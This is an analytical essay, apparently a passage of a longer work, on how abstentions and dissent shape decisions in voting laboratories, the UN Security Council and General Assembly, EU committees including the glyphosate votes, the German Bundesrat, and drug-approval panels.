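In Bonn, everyone had evidence of the same quality, and choosing "abstain" was a mild vote against. Other experiments study members who abstain because they know too little. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2005, final version 2010), Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested whether uninformed people leave the decision to others when voting is free.

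In the design that Houser, Morton and Stratman describe, one jar held three red and nine white balls, and the other held three yellow and nine white balls. A subject who drew a red or yellow ball knew which jar the group had, while a subject who drew a white ball learned nothing. Each subject could then guess the jar or abstain, and the majority of guesses decided the outcome.

In a group of seven, if everyone with a white ball abstains, the group goes wrong only when nobody drew a colored ball and a coin toss picks the wrong answer, which happens 6.7 percent of the time. If those with white balls guess at random instead, the error rate is 24 percent, because their guesses can outvote the people who know the answer.

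Uninformed subjects tended to abstain, although voting cost them nothing. In some versions, the experimenters added partisans, who voted for the same jar whatever the evidence. Uninformed subjects can then do better by voting for the other jar, which cancels the partisan votes and leaves the decision to informed subjects. Battaglini and colleagues found that subjects adjusted their votes in this direction, though not fully or uniformly. Turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions still came close to the predictions.

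In *Let the Experts Decide?* (2011), Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran tested the harder case in which the less informed members know something useful. If two members of a committee of three are each right 70 percent of the time and the third, the expert, is right 95 percent of the time, the other two should abstain, because the expert alone errs in 5 percent of cases and the majority of three in 11 percent. If the expert is right only 80 percent of the time, all three should vote, because the majority errs in 17 percent of cases and the expert alone in 20 percent.

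Morton and Tyran found that when some members knew much more than others, groups mostly left the decision to the better informed, as they should. When the difference was small, many of the less informed still abstained, although the group would have done better with their votes. Morton and Tyran suggest that letting the experts decide is a social norm that people follow whether or not it suits the situation. This is a reason for an approval body to be wary of abstentions by members who have run their own tests, since they may underrate their evidence because another member has better credentials.

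### Audiences, rivals and unequal stakes

Nobody outside the Bonn laboratory knew how any subject had voted, and the subjects didn't know who was in their group. The experiment therefore tested whether people use a plain no to add evidence to the group's decision, but not whether they would use one to put a doubt on record before an employer, a court or the public.

Other experiments, using different voting rules, have studied the effect of an audience. Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes, in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested a model in which committee members want to appear competent. Making their discussions or votes visible to an observer reduced the sharing of evidence and changed how often committees erred, although subjects revealed more than theory predicted. Andrea Mattozzi and Marcos Nakaguma (2015), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, studied members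 who could abstain and who leaned toward one option. Their experiments supported a model in which public voting leads to better decisions than secret voting when members are strongly biased, and to worse ones when the bias is weak. An observer can therefore change how members vote even when the counting rule stays the same, and the good results for majority with veto come only from secret ballots.

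All nine members in Bonn also wanted the same outcome. Bouton and colleagues argue that adding private-value members wouldn't change the comparison between rules with a veto, provided that everyone votes strategically. The labeling result is a reason to doubt that everyone would. Earlier experiments by John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter (2010) and others studied vetoes among members with conflicting interests, but those members were bargaining and had no evidence to pool. Neither kind of experiment covers a company that holds real safety data and also stands to gain if a rival is refused approval.

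A wrong approval and a wrong rejection each cost the Bonn subjects 90 talers. In theory, raising the cost of a wrong approval makes doubters under unanimity more willing to vote no. The subjects already voted no twice as often as predicted when the costs were equal, so a body that required unanimity and feared a catastrophe might reject nearly everything. For anyone who wants to adopt majority with veto, it matters more whether fear of a bad approval would also lead members to overuse the veto, and an experiment with equal payoffs can't answer that question.

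Members may also behave differently when they know that the outcome depends on them. In the models, people already vote as if they were pivotal, so telling a common-value member that they are pivotal should give them no new reason to change their vote. *Pivotal Voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) found that the opportunity to tip a group's decision skews votes, in juries and elsewhere. A member who has just watched eight colleagues approve a proposal may feel a pressure that the Bonn subjects, who voted simultaneously and anonymously, did not.

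The students lacked expertise, but they had far more practice than most committees get. They made 50 similar decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right, even when they had refused. Their earlier rounds suggest how groups do without that practice. In the first 25 rounds with a decisive signal, 25 percent of subjects with a red ball under majority with veto voted a plain no instead of vetoing, twice the later share. Groups erred in 19.7 percent of decisions in those rounds, compared with 13.3 percent later. A committee that decides four cases a year would need more than six years to reach its twenty-sixth decision, and it would seldom find out whether the proposals it refused had been good.

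## Voting records of states in the United Nations, the European Union and Germany

Diplomats get far more practice with their voting rules than the students in Bonn did, and they vote on matters their governments care about. Many of their votes are public, so allies, rivals and voters at home can react to them. But researchers cannot check what a delegate privately thought of a proposal, or whether the proposal was a good one.

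### How an abstention stopped being a veto

The UN Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a decision on a substantive matter needs "an affirmative vote of nine members including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this makes a permanent member's abstention a veto, because a member that abstains hasn't concurred. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) reports that the future permanent members gave the impression that abstentions would count as vetoes at the 1945 San Francisco conference, where states agreed on the Charter, while still debating in private what effect an abstention should have.

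The Security Council established through practice that a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. In April 1946, the Soviet delegate abstained on a resolution about Spain, noting that a no vote from him would make its adoption impossible. The Council treated the resolution as adopted. On 1 August 1947, the British delegate said he would abstain on a resolution about Indonesia and did not want this to count as a veto. No member objected when the Council's president, a Syrian, replied that this was already "jurisprudence in the Security Council" and that the required concurring votes were those of the permanent members who took part in the voting.

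In 1971, the International Court of Justice confirmed this reading in an advisory opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia. It found that UN members had generally accepted the practice, and that a permanent member only has to vote no to stop a resolution. Permanent members could thus withhold support without blocking a resolution, without any change to the Charter's text.

A permanent member's abstention can still help defeat a resolution, because it doesn't count toward the nine yes votes required. In May 2015, resolution 2220 on small arms passed with exactly nine, while China, Russia and four elected members abstained. If one more member had abstained, it would have failed. According to *Resolution passed by minimum number of affirmative votes* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council), it was one of only 17 resolutions to pass with the minimum, and one of four since the Council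 grew from 11 to 15 members in 1966.

A resolution can pass without a yes vote from any permanent member. In December 1973, resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference, received ten yes votes, all from elected members. Four permanent members abstained and China did not take part. This could not have happened in the smaller Council, which required seven yes votes and had only six elected members. Sievers and Daws count four resolutions that passed while four permanent members abstained. The most recent was resolution 2504 of January 2020, on aid deliveries to Syria, for which France was the only permanent member to vote yes.

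### How often permanent members abstain

*Non-Consensus Decision-Making in the Security Council* (2014), by the independent organization Security Council Report, counts the permanent members' abstentions on resolutions adopted from 1990 to mid-December 2013. China abstained 58 times, Russia 40, the United States 10 and France 7, while the United Kingdom did not abstain. These add up to 115 abstentions, but permanent members sometimes abstain together, so between 58 and 115 resolutions passed with at least one of them abstaining.

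By comparison, permanent members cast 36 vetoes between 1990 and 2014, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). They therefore abstained on adopted resolutions about three times as often as they vetoed drafts. The comparison is loose because a permanent member can often stop a draft by threatening a veto, and the count excludes such threats.

Dissent on adopted resolutions has since become much more common. The first two columns of figures below come from Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and the last is calculated from them.

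| Period | Resolutions adopted | Share adopted unanimously | Non-unanimous resolutions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2023 | 589 | 83.9% | 9.5 |
| 2024 | 46 | 65.2% | 16 |
| 2025 | 44 | 61.4% | 17 |

The unanimous share has fallen because the Council adopts fewer resolutions that everyone supports, down from about 49 a year to 27, and adopts more over someone's dissent. Members sometimes let a resolution pass even when they can't agree on its text.

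In February 2025, the United States proposed resolution 2774, which called for a swift end to the war in Ukraine without mentioning Ukraine's territorial integrity. The Council's five European members proposed amendments to add this, and Russia vetoed two of them. France and the United Kingdom could have vetoed the resolution, but they abstained with Denmark, Greece and Slovenia, and it passed with ten yes votes.

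China and Russia also abstained in November 2025 on resolution 2803, which endorsed the American plan to end the war in Gaza and authorized a new Board of Peace and an international force for the territory. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025) records their reasons. China's delegate said that the text was "vague and unclear" about how the board and the force would be organized, that it gave the UN no effective part, and that the United States had rushed the negotiations. Russia's delegate objected that the text left out the two-state solution, and warned that the force's combat-like tasks could make it a party to the conflict.

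Several members that voted yes raised similar concerns. Slovenia wanted clear terms of reference for the board, Somalia regretted the missing reference to two states, and Pakistan listed important suggestions that the United States had not adopted. Panama's delegate, who also voted yes, said that "the perfect is the enemy of the good". The speeches show that many more members had doubts than the two the tally suggests, and that they disagreed about whether the doubts justified withholding a yes.

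Abstaining once doesn't commit a member to blocking later. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained in September 2025 when the UN Security Council created a force to fight gangs in Haiti. The same three abstained again in September 2026 when the Council extended the force's mandate for six months, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*.

### Present but not voting

A Council member can also attend a vote without voting yes or no or formally abstaining. The Charter neither provides for this nor rules it out. Sievers and Daws (2024), in *Algeria's non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote*, trace the practice to 1947. It became common after the People's Republic of China took over China's seat in 1971 and stayed out of 73 votes in ten years. China at first refused to vote on matters arising from decisions made while the government in Taiwan held the seat, and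 it also stayed out of most votes on peacekeeping.

When a permanent member of the Security Council does not participate in a vote, the effect on the result is the same as if it had abstained. Governments have declined to vote in protest, or to show firm opposition without casting a veto. In 1999, France did not vote on a short extension of the Iraq Oil for Food Programme because it thought the draft really served another purpose. Other governments have found a matter too painful to vote on, as Yemen did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Its delegate spoke of "sorrow and embarrassment" because Iraq and Kuwait were both Arab countries.

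Algeria revived non-participation in October 2024, when the Council renewed the UN mission in Western Sahara. No member had used it since 2001. Algeria's delegate accused the United States, which had drafted the text, of ignoring the Council's guidelines on inclusive negotiation. He also said the text neglected the Sahrawi people's right to self-determination. Russia and Mozambique abstained on the same resolution. Sievers and Daws think non-participation now attracts more attention than an abstention, and possibly more than a vote against, because it is so rare. It would attract much less attention if other members did it regularly.

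### When the Charter requires a member to abstain

Article 27(3) also addresses conflicts of interest. A Council member that is a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, so a permanent member can't veto recommendations about its own dispute. The rule doesn't apply when the Council acts under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force.

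Members followed the rule at first. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by the United Kingdom and one by Egypt. Members later complied less often, and one scholar has identified 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. In 1960, however, Argentina cited the rule and did not take part in a vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

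In March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that would have declared a planned referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft urged "all parties" to resolve "this dispute" peacefully, so it fell under Article 27(3). Yet no Council member objected to Russia's vote at the meeting (Sievers and Daws, 2017, *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*). Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known the rule well, and that the other permanent members may have feared losing their own votes in future disputes.

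Pressure to revive the rule has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. World leaders endorsed the rule in the UN's Pact for the Future in 2024. When the Council debated its working methods in November 2025, nine states outside the Council called for compliance, but no Council member did.

The rule is also hard to apply, because lawyers disagree about what counts as a "dispute" and who is a "party" to it. Drafters sometimes leave it unclear which chapter of the Charter a resolution falls under, because vagueness helps members agree. A body that wants members with a conflict of interest to step aside therefore needs a clear definition of such a conflict and someone other than its members to apply it.

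### Staying away from the General Assembly

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly decides by a majority of members present and voting, or by two thirds of them on important questions, and its rules treat members that abstain as not voting. An abstention and an absence therefore have the same effect on the result, so a government that deliberately chooses between them must be thinking about how others will react.

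Abstentions go into the official record, and newspapers report them. In February 2023, the UN General Assembly voted by 141 to 7, with 32 abstentions, for a resolution on the war in Ukraine, and the *Washington Post* listed every country that had abstained. Absences rarely get such coverage. Absences also helped some governments in Washington. The State Department reports to Congress each year on how often other countries vote with the United States, and until 2022 it left absences out of the calculation, so a country could improve its score by skipping votes on which it disagreed with the United States.

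Many absences are unrelated to diplomacy. Some missions to the UN have only four or five officials, who can't attend every meeting. Since 1990, more than 60 countries have also lost their vote for part or all of a year because they owed the UN too much money. To exclude these cases, political scientists count an absence as strategic only if the country voted on another resolution the same day. By this measure, strategic absences made up about 3 percent of all possible votes on 2,436 resolutions between 1990 and 2021, or about six per resolution.

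Regression analysis links these absences to pressure from powerful states. It controls for factors such as the topic, the closeness of the vote, and each country's alliances and unpaid dues. On votes the State Department had listed as important, allies of the United States were less likely than usual to be strategically absent, while other countries were more likely to be. The difference was largest among the poorest countries. When the United States voted yes and Russia voted no, the odds of a strategic absence were 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as otherwise. When the United States voted no and Russia voted yes, the odds fell by a factor of about 1.3.

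The reversal makes sense if both absences and abstentions affect how legitimate a resolution looks. The United States usually can't change whether a resolution passes, but it can try to influence how broad the majority looks. When it supports a resolution, it would rather have a reluctant country stay away than abstain publicly, and when it opposes one, it prefers the public abstention. A State Department official said in an interview that permanent members quietly encourage small countries facing conflicting pressures to stay away.

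Opposition between the United States and Russia had a statistically significant association with strategic absences but not with abstentions. Countries were more likely to be strategically absent when others were, and more likely to abstain when others abstained, but abstentions by some did not predict absences by others. These results suggest that governments use absences and abstentions for different purposes. The difference in significance is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because one result can be significant and another not even if the real difference between them is small.

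The measure of strategic absence is also imperfect, because it includes delegates who arrived late or stepped out for a phone call. The results held when the count included only countries that had voted earlier that day. Phone calls could still distort the figures, but there is no obvious reason they would be more common when the United States votes yes against Russia.

Absence from a vote becomes conspicuous when dozens of countries coordinate it. In 1992, 58 countries skipped the vote on a UN General Assembly resolution criticizing how a small group of states managed Antarctica, although they voted on the resolutions immediately before and after it. Most parties to the Antarctic Treaty stayed away, so the countries running the continent had visibly ignored the resolution.

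### Two meanings of abstention in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union adopts most laws by qualified majority. At least 55 percent of the member states, or 15 of 27, must vote yes, and together they must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention adds to neither total, so it has the same effect as a no vote. Under the treaties, however, fewer than four states can't block a proposal by population alone. If three large states abstain and the other 24 vote yes, the proposal passes even if the 24 represent less than 65 percent of the population.

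The treaties require unanimity for sensitive matters such as taxation and most of foreign policy. Under Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, abstentions do not prevent a unanimous decision. If 14 states vote yes and 13 abstain, a proposal fails under qualified majority voting but passes under unanimity. A minister with doubts therefore has to know which treaty article a proposal is based on to tell whether abstaining can help block it.

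An EU member state that abstains from a unanimous decision must normally still carry it out. In foreign and security policy, Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union also allows constructive abstention, in which a state makes a formal declaration when it abstains. The state then doesn't have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it.

The decision fails if the states that opt out in this way make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the EU's population. With 27 members, up to eight states can always use constructive abstention without blocking the decision, whatever their population. Nine or more can do so only if they represent less than a third of the population. Ordinary abstentions don't count toward these thresholds, so a state that wants to express doubt without risking the decision can abstain without making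 the declaration, but it must then comply.

Governments have rarely used constructive abstention. Cyprus, which doesn't recognize Kosovo, used it in 2008 when the EU set up its police and justice mission there. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the militarily neutral states Austria, Ireland and Malta used it when the EU agreed to pay for lethal weapons, and put their money toward non-lethal aid instead. Hungary used it in October 2022 when the EU created a training mission for Ukrainian soldiers.

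In all these cases, the abstaining government wanted both to record a doubt and to stay out of an action that the others could carry out without it. Constructive abstention works because a mission can go ahead with fewer participants. It would be less useful for a decision that affects every member regardless of how they voted.

Leaders sometimes choose to leave the room during a decision, as Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, did in December 2023 while the other EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. His absence allowed them to announce an agreement and allowed him to tell Hungarians that he had taken no part in it.

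### Dissent for an audience at home

Under qualified majority voting, as under an absolute majority, a minister's choice between a no and an abstention is only a message.

Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2017), in *Government Responsiveness in the European Union*, looked for such messages in the laws the Council had adopted since 1999. They found that governments were more likely to oppose proposals extending the EU's authority when their own voters were skeptical of the EU. This link alone doesn't prove that ministers were signaling to voters, because skeptical voters may also elect skeptical ministers. But the link was stronger where European integration was a prominent issue in domestic party politics and voters were paying attention, which fits the signaling explanation better.

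A public record can also discourage dissent. Novak (2013), in *The Silence of Ministers*, argued that outvoted ministers often keep quiet to avoid blame, because a recorded no shows people at home that their minister lost. Whether ministers want their opposition recorded depends on whether they expect praise for resisting or criticism for failing to get a better deal, so the same objection may appear in the minutes of one vote and be missing from another.

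### Divided coalitions in the German Bundesrat

The 16 German states have between three and six votes each in the Bundesrat, for a total of 69. Each state must cast all its votes the same way. Ordinary decisions need 35 yes votes and constitutional amendments need 46, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

Most state governments are coalitions, often between a party in the national government and one that opposes it. When the partners can't agree on a federal proposal, they abstain, and many coalition agreements require this. Käufl and colleagues explain that abstaining keeps federal disputes from breaking up state governments. This suits both partners, but it favors the one that opposes the proposal, because an abstention has the effect of a no. The other partner gains only that the minutes record an abstention instead of a no.

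Which coalition partner benefits from an abstention depends on the motion. Some federal laws need the Bundesrat's consent, and an abstention works against those. For others, the Bundesrat can only object, which takes 35 yes votes, so an abstention works against the objection and helps the law. A coalition that always abstains when it is divided will therefore hinder some federal laws and help others, even if its partners disagree about all of them in the same way.

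As more varied coalitions came to power in the states, abstentions made it harder to reach 35 votes. Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's interior minister from 2005 to 2009, proposed measuring both thresholds against the yes and no votes alone. If a proposal gets 30 yes votes, 15 no votes and 24 abstentions, it fails under the existing rule but would pass under Schäuble's.

Käufl and colleagues estimated the effect with the same random-voting model as Lindner, in which every state is equally likely to abstain. If no state abstains, a proposal has a 50 percent chance of reaching 35 votes. The chance falls to about 35 percent if each state abstains a tenth of the time, and to about 9 percent if each abstains a third of the time. Under Schäuble's rule, the chance stays close to 50 percent. The reform would hardly change any state's share of the total voting power.

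A less welcome effect of Schäuble's rule is that constitutional amendments would become slightly easier to pass as abstentions increased. In the example above, an amendment could pass with 30 votes, which is exactly two thirds of the 45 cast but less than half of the chamber's 69. Käufl and colleagues suggest that the Bundesrat could ignore abstentions in ordinary decisions but keep counting them against constitutional amendments.

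The model shows how the arithmetic works, but it can't predict how many more laws the Bundesrat would pass. Käufl and colleagues could not find enough voting data in the archives to estimate how often each state abstains. States also don't vote at random, since those governed by the same parties tend to vote alike. The reform could also change how coalitions behave. A party that opposes a proposal would no longer benefit from abstaining, so it might insist on a no vote and cause the quarrel that the abstention clause was meant to prevent.

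### Proposals and motives missing from the record

*United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026), a dataset from the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library, has 41,349 entries, one for each member's vote on each resolution. It covers only resolutions that passed, so it includes thousands of yes votes and many abstentions but none of the 320 successful vetoes that permanent members cast between 1946 and 2025.

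Adding the vetoed drafts would still leave out those that sponsors gave up or weakened because a permanent member threatened a veto, which diplomats call the pocket veto. Security Council Report notes that a written record exists only if someone circulates the draft as an official document, which sponsors usually do only when they expect it to pass. The organization proposes that a think tank or university document such threats by systematically interviewing Council members. Until someone does, a low number of vetoes could mean either that the permanent members agree or that their threats work.

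Sponsors also force votes they know they will lose. Sievers and Daws (2019) report in *As seen with Venezuela, Council members are increasingly using votes* that from 2010 to early 2019, 20 drafts met a predictable veto and nine fell short of the required yes votes. In the previous ten years, the figures were 14 and one. In February 2019, the United States and Russia each brought a draft on Venezuela to a vote, and both failed, as expected. Indonesia abstained on both and said the drafts were too political. Its vote could not have changed either result, so its abstentions are weak evidence of how it would have voted if the outcome had depended on it.

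China's abstentions are similarly hard to interpret when Russia casts a veto. Over the past decade, China has abstained on several drafts that Russia alone vetoed, including ones on Syria, Mali and North Korea. China may have been content to see these drafts pass, or it may have wanted them to fail and let Russia take the blame. The votes fit either explanation, because one veto was enough to block each draft.

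## Bodies that approve risky products and research

EU governments vote on whether companies may sell pesticides and genetically modified crops. A draft that gets too few votes in the Security Council or the Bundesrat fails, but in these EU votes it can still become law.

### How abstentions hand the decision to the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the approval and submits it to a committee with a representative from each member state. A Commission official chairs the committee but does not vote. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out this procedure and also governs the committee of member states under the EU's AI Act.

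The committee uses the Council's qualified majority, which requires 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population. It delivers a positive opinion if the yes votes reach that level, a negative opinion if the no votes do, and "no opinion" if neither side does. An abstention adds nothing to either side, but the state and its population still count in the totals used to calculate the percentages. Abstaining therefore makes approval and rejection harder to reach by the same amount.

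If the committee gives no opinion on a draft concerning products that affect the health of people, animals or plants, the Commission must amend the draft, drop it, or send it to an appeal committee, where more senior officials represent the same states.

| Result of the vote | After the first committee | After the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority for | Commission must adopt the draft | Commission must adopt the draft |
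| Qualified majority against | Commission can't adopt it, but can amend or appeal | Commission can't adopt it |
| Neither (no opinion) | Commission can't adopt it, but can amend or appeal | Commission may adopt it |

In the first committee, enough abstentions temporarily block the draft. If governments abstain again in the appeal committee, they can prevent a positive opinion but not approval, because the decision then falls to the Commission, which wrote the draft and usually still wants it.

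The Commission also has less discretion than the word "may" implies. A company that applies for an authorization has a right to a decision within a reasonable time, and the EU's General Court once found that the Commission had failed to act when it left an application pending after a vote that produced no opinion. However, the regulation's preamble says that in sensitive fields such as food safety, the Commission should avoid, as far as possible, going against a "predominant position" in the appeal committee that the measure is inappropriate. The preamble does not specify how many states make a position predominant.

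When the chair collects votes in writing, a state that neither objects nor explicitly abstains by the deadline has tacitly agreed. The Helvetic Republic also counted silence as consent in 1802, but an EU government, unlike the Swiss voters, knows the rule beforehand, can abstain explicitly, and can normally end the written procedure by asking for a meeting.

### How often committees deliver no opinion

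Deadlock is rare overall and concentrated in a few subjects. EU committees delivered 1,726 opinions in 2015, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Two were negative and 36, about 2 percent, were cases of no opinion. Ten of the 36 went to the appeal committee, which also failed to reach an opinion on any of them. From 2011 to 2015 the appeal committee received 40 cases and reached no opinion in 36 of them.

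By the time of the proposal, the member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorizing a genetically modified organism. Every draft authorization ended in no opinion, first in the ordinary committee and then on appeal, so the Commission made each decision without the states' support.

Most committee business is routine, and the chair must look for solutions with the widest possible support, which includes amending a draft before the vote. The 36 cases are those in which that effort failed. The low overall rate therefore doesn't show that governments agree on 98 percent of difficult questions.

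Since 2015 the EU has partly dealt with the deadlock over genetically modified crops by letting governments ban the growing of an authorized crop on their territory. The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for modified food and feed the same year. Like constructive abstention in foreign policy, an opt-out works less well if the hazard crosses borders.

### Three votes on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world, and EU governments have argued for years over whether it is safe. They renewed its approval for five years in 2017, but could not agree in 2023 on renewing it for ten.

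| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Population of states voting yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2017, appeal committee | 18 | 9 | 1 | 65.7% | positive opinion |
| 13 October 2023, first committee | 18 | 3 | 6 | 55% | no opinion |
| 16 November 2023, appeal committee | 17 | 3 | 7 | about 42% | no opinion |

The November 2017 draft passed and the October 2023 draft failed, although each got eighteen yes votes and the 2017 draft had three times as many opponents. In 2023, France and Germany abstained. France has about 15 percent of the EU's population and Germany about 19 percent, so a yes from either would have been enough to pass the draft.

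The 2017 figures come from the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2017), and the October 2023 count comes from Food Ingredients First's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote*. *I very much regret this*, by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, lists Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg as opponents in the November vote and Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Italy, Malta and the Netherlands as abstaining. Italy was the only country to change its vote between the two meetings, from yes to abstention. Without Italy's support, a yes vote from just one of France or Germany would not have been enough to pass the draft.

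If all seven abstaining governments had instead voted no in November, there would have been ten opponents, short of the 15 needed for a negative opinion, and the result would still have been no opinion. Their choice between voting no and abstaining therefore had no legal effect. It could matter only as a message or by persuading the Commission that a predominant position had formed.

The Commission adopted the renewal on 28 November 2023, less than three weeks before the old approval ran out. It gave its reasons for choosing ten years in the legal text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023). Two full assessments since 2012 had found nothing to show that glyphosate failed the legal criteria, so the Commission thought new evidence was unlikely to change the result soon, but research had intensified and might still produce such evidence. The regulation also limits impurities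 and the amount used per hectare, and provides that governments should not authorize spraying to dry out a crop before harvest.

### What the abstaining governments wanted

Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* reports that France abstained because it wanted a seven-year renewal. After the vote, a Commission spokesman said that a shorter period was legally possible but would still need a qualified majority, and a colleague added that there was no time left before 15 December. France's abstention helped to deny the draft a positive opinion but did not shorten the renewal. The first vote was held two months before the approval expired, which left little time to bargain over terms.

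In 2017, three governments abstained in the first committee because they wanted glyphosate approved for more than five years, then voted yes on appeal "in a spirit of compromise", according to the European Commission. An outsider who counted their abstentions as doubts about safety would have misread their position.

Germany also switched from abstention to yes. Its agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, ordered the change although the environment minister, from the other governing party, opposed the renewal. Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked him. Germany's vote decided the result, because the country had about 16 percent of the EU's population at the time and the yes side cleared the population threshold by only 0.7 percentage points. Divided coalitions in the German states abstain in the Bundesrat to avoid this kind of quarrel.

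A third motive for abstaining appeared in 2022, when the Commission proposed extending glyphosate's approval by one year because the scientific assessment was late. Germany abstained, partly because its agriculture ministry wanted to wait for the experts' opinion, organic-market.info reported. That seems reasonable, but the law required the Commission to extend the approval if the delay wasn't the applicant's fault. The appeal committee again delivered no opinion, and the Commission went ahead, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*, so glyphosate stayed on the market during the delay.

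These reasons are hard to recover from the official record. A committee member may have a position entered in the minutes, but the committees' confidentiality rules cover individual votes, and the Commission publishes only totals. The minutes of the 2017 meeting include several delegations' reasons but identify the delegations only as "one Member State" or "three Member States". The public knows how countries voted in 2023 mainly because governments told the press. In September 2022 the General Court annulled Commission decisions refusing access to documents that showed individual states' positions. The Commission appealed, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)664* (2023).

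### The proposal to ignore abstentions

In September 2016, Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker complained that governments which couldn't agree on glyphosate were forcing the Commission to decide, and said "that is not democracy". The proposal that followed in February 2017 attributed much of the problem to abstentions and absences. Both make deadlock more likely because abstaining and absent governments still count in the totals used to calculate a majority. They also let a government avoid an unpopular choice while the Commission takes the blame.

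The European Commission proposed four changes, all confined to the appeal committee. Only states that voted yes or no would count in calculating the qualified majority. The chair could call a further meeting of ministers after a deadlock. The Commission would publish each state's vote. It could also ask the Council for a non-binding opinion.

The first change would have turned both glyphosate votes of 2023 into clear approvals. In November, 17 of the 20 states that took a side voted yes, and they had more than 90 percent of those states' combined population. The Commission would then have had to renew the approval, which it did anyway. If no government had changed its vote, the reform would have changed who was responsible for the decision but not the decision itself. But a government that abstained because the Commission would be blamed for the outcome might have voted no if abstaining had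 no effect.

The proposal added a quorum to keep a handful of states from deciding for everyone. Under the operative text (EU Monitor, 2017), a vote would be valid only if a simple majority of member states took part, and abstaining would not count as taking part. With today's 27 members, at least 14 would have to vote yes or no. Eight yes votes could then be enough for a positive opinion if those states had 65 percent of the participating population.

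This quorum would also have brought back the no-show paradox. Suppose 13 states vote yes and 14 abstain. The vote is invalid, the committee delivers no opinion, and the Commission remains free to refuse. If one abstaining state votes no instead, the vote becomes valid, with 13 of the 14 participating states in favor. One state can't form a blocking minority, however large its population, so the Commission must approve. An approval quorum would have guarded against thin majorities without allowing a no vote to help the proposal pass.

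In March 2020, some members of the European Parliament tabled amendments in its legal affairs committee that would have deleted the quorum passage and required the Commission to send every deadlock to the Council for a final decision. The legislative tracking site Parltrack reproduces the amendments. This change would make ministers answerable, but they vote by the same qualified majority and could deadlock again.

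Parliament adopted its own version in December 2020, by 429 votes to 85 with 182 abstentions. European Sources Online reports considerable opposition in the Council, which could not agree on a position, and in July 2024 Parltrack still listed the file as awaiting Parliament's first reading. The reform needed the consent of the governments in the Council, and it would have taken away their option of privately leaving an unpopular decision to the Commission.

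### Published dissent on new medicines

In the EU, scientific experts vote on a medicine before governments do. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, at the European Medicines Agency, assesses whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Each member state nominates one member, and the committee can add up to five more for their expertise.

Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 requires the committee to do its best to reach a scientific consensus. If it can't, its opinion consists of the majority's position and the divergent positions, with the grounds for each. The committee's rules of procedure require an absolute majority of the members entitled to vote, so with 32 members a drug needs 17 yes votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a no.

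The agency publishes the dissenters' names and arguments with its assessment of the drug. A member who finds the trial data too weak can therefore explain why to doctors, patients and other regulators, even after losing the vote. Publishing both names and arguments makes a dissent much easier to check against later evidence than publishing only the arguments, as the glyphosate minutes did, or only the names, as a bare roll call does. Dissent still makes approval harder, because a member who withholds a yes leaves one fewer vote toward the 17 needed.

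A refusal is not always final. In July 2024 the committee recommended against lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. The company asked for a re-examination, and in November the committee recommended the drug except for patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises this risk. The committee's objection changed the terms of the approval, whereas France's objection to approving glyphosate for ten years did not.

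The published opinions leave out many of the weakest applications, because companies often withdraw when they learn that the committee is leaning toward a negative opinion. Counting only the votes in published opinions would therefore make the committee look more favorable to new drugs than it was in its deliberations.

### Advisory votes at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on some drugs and medical devices. The panels vote, but federal regulations leave the decision to the agency's commissioner, so no member's vote can formally decide the outcome. Since the FDA issued guidance in 2008, members have normally voted simultaneously, so that early votes don't sway later ones. Each member then states their vote and their reasons for the record. The tally shows abstentions separately.

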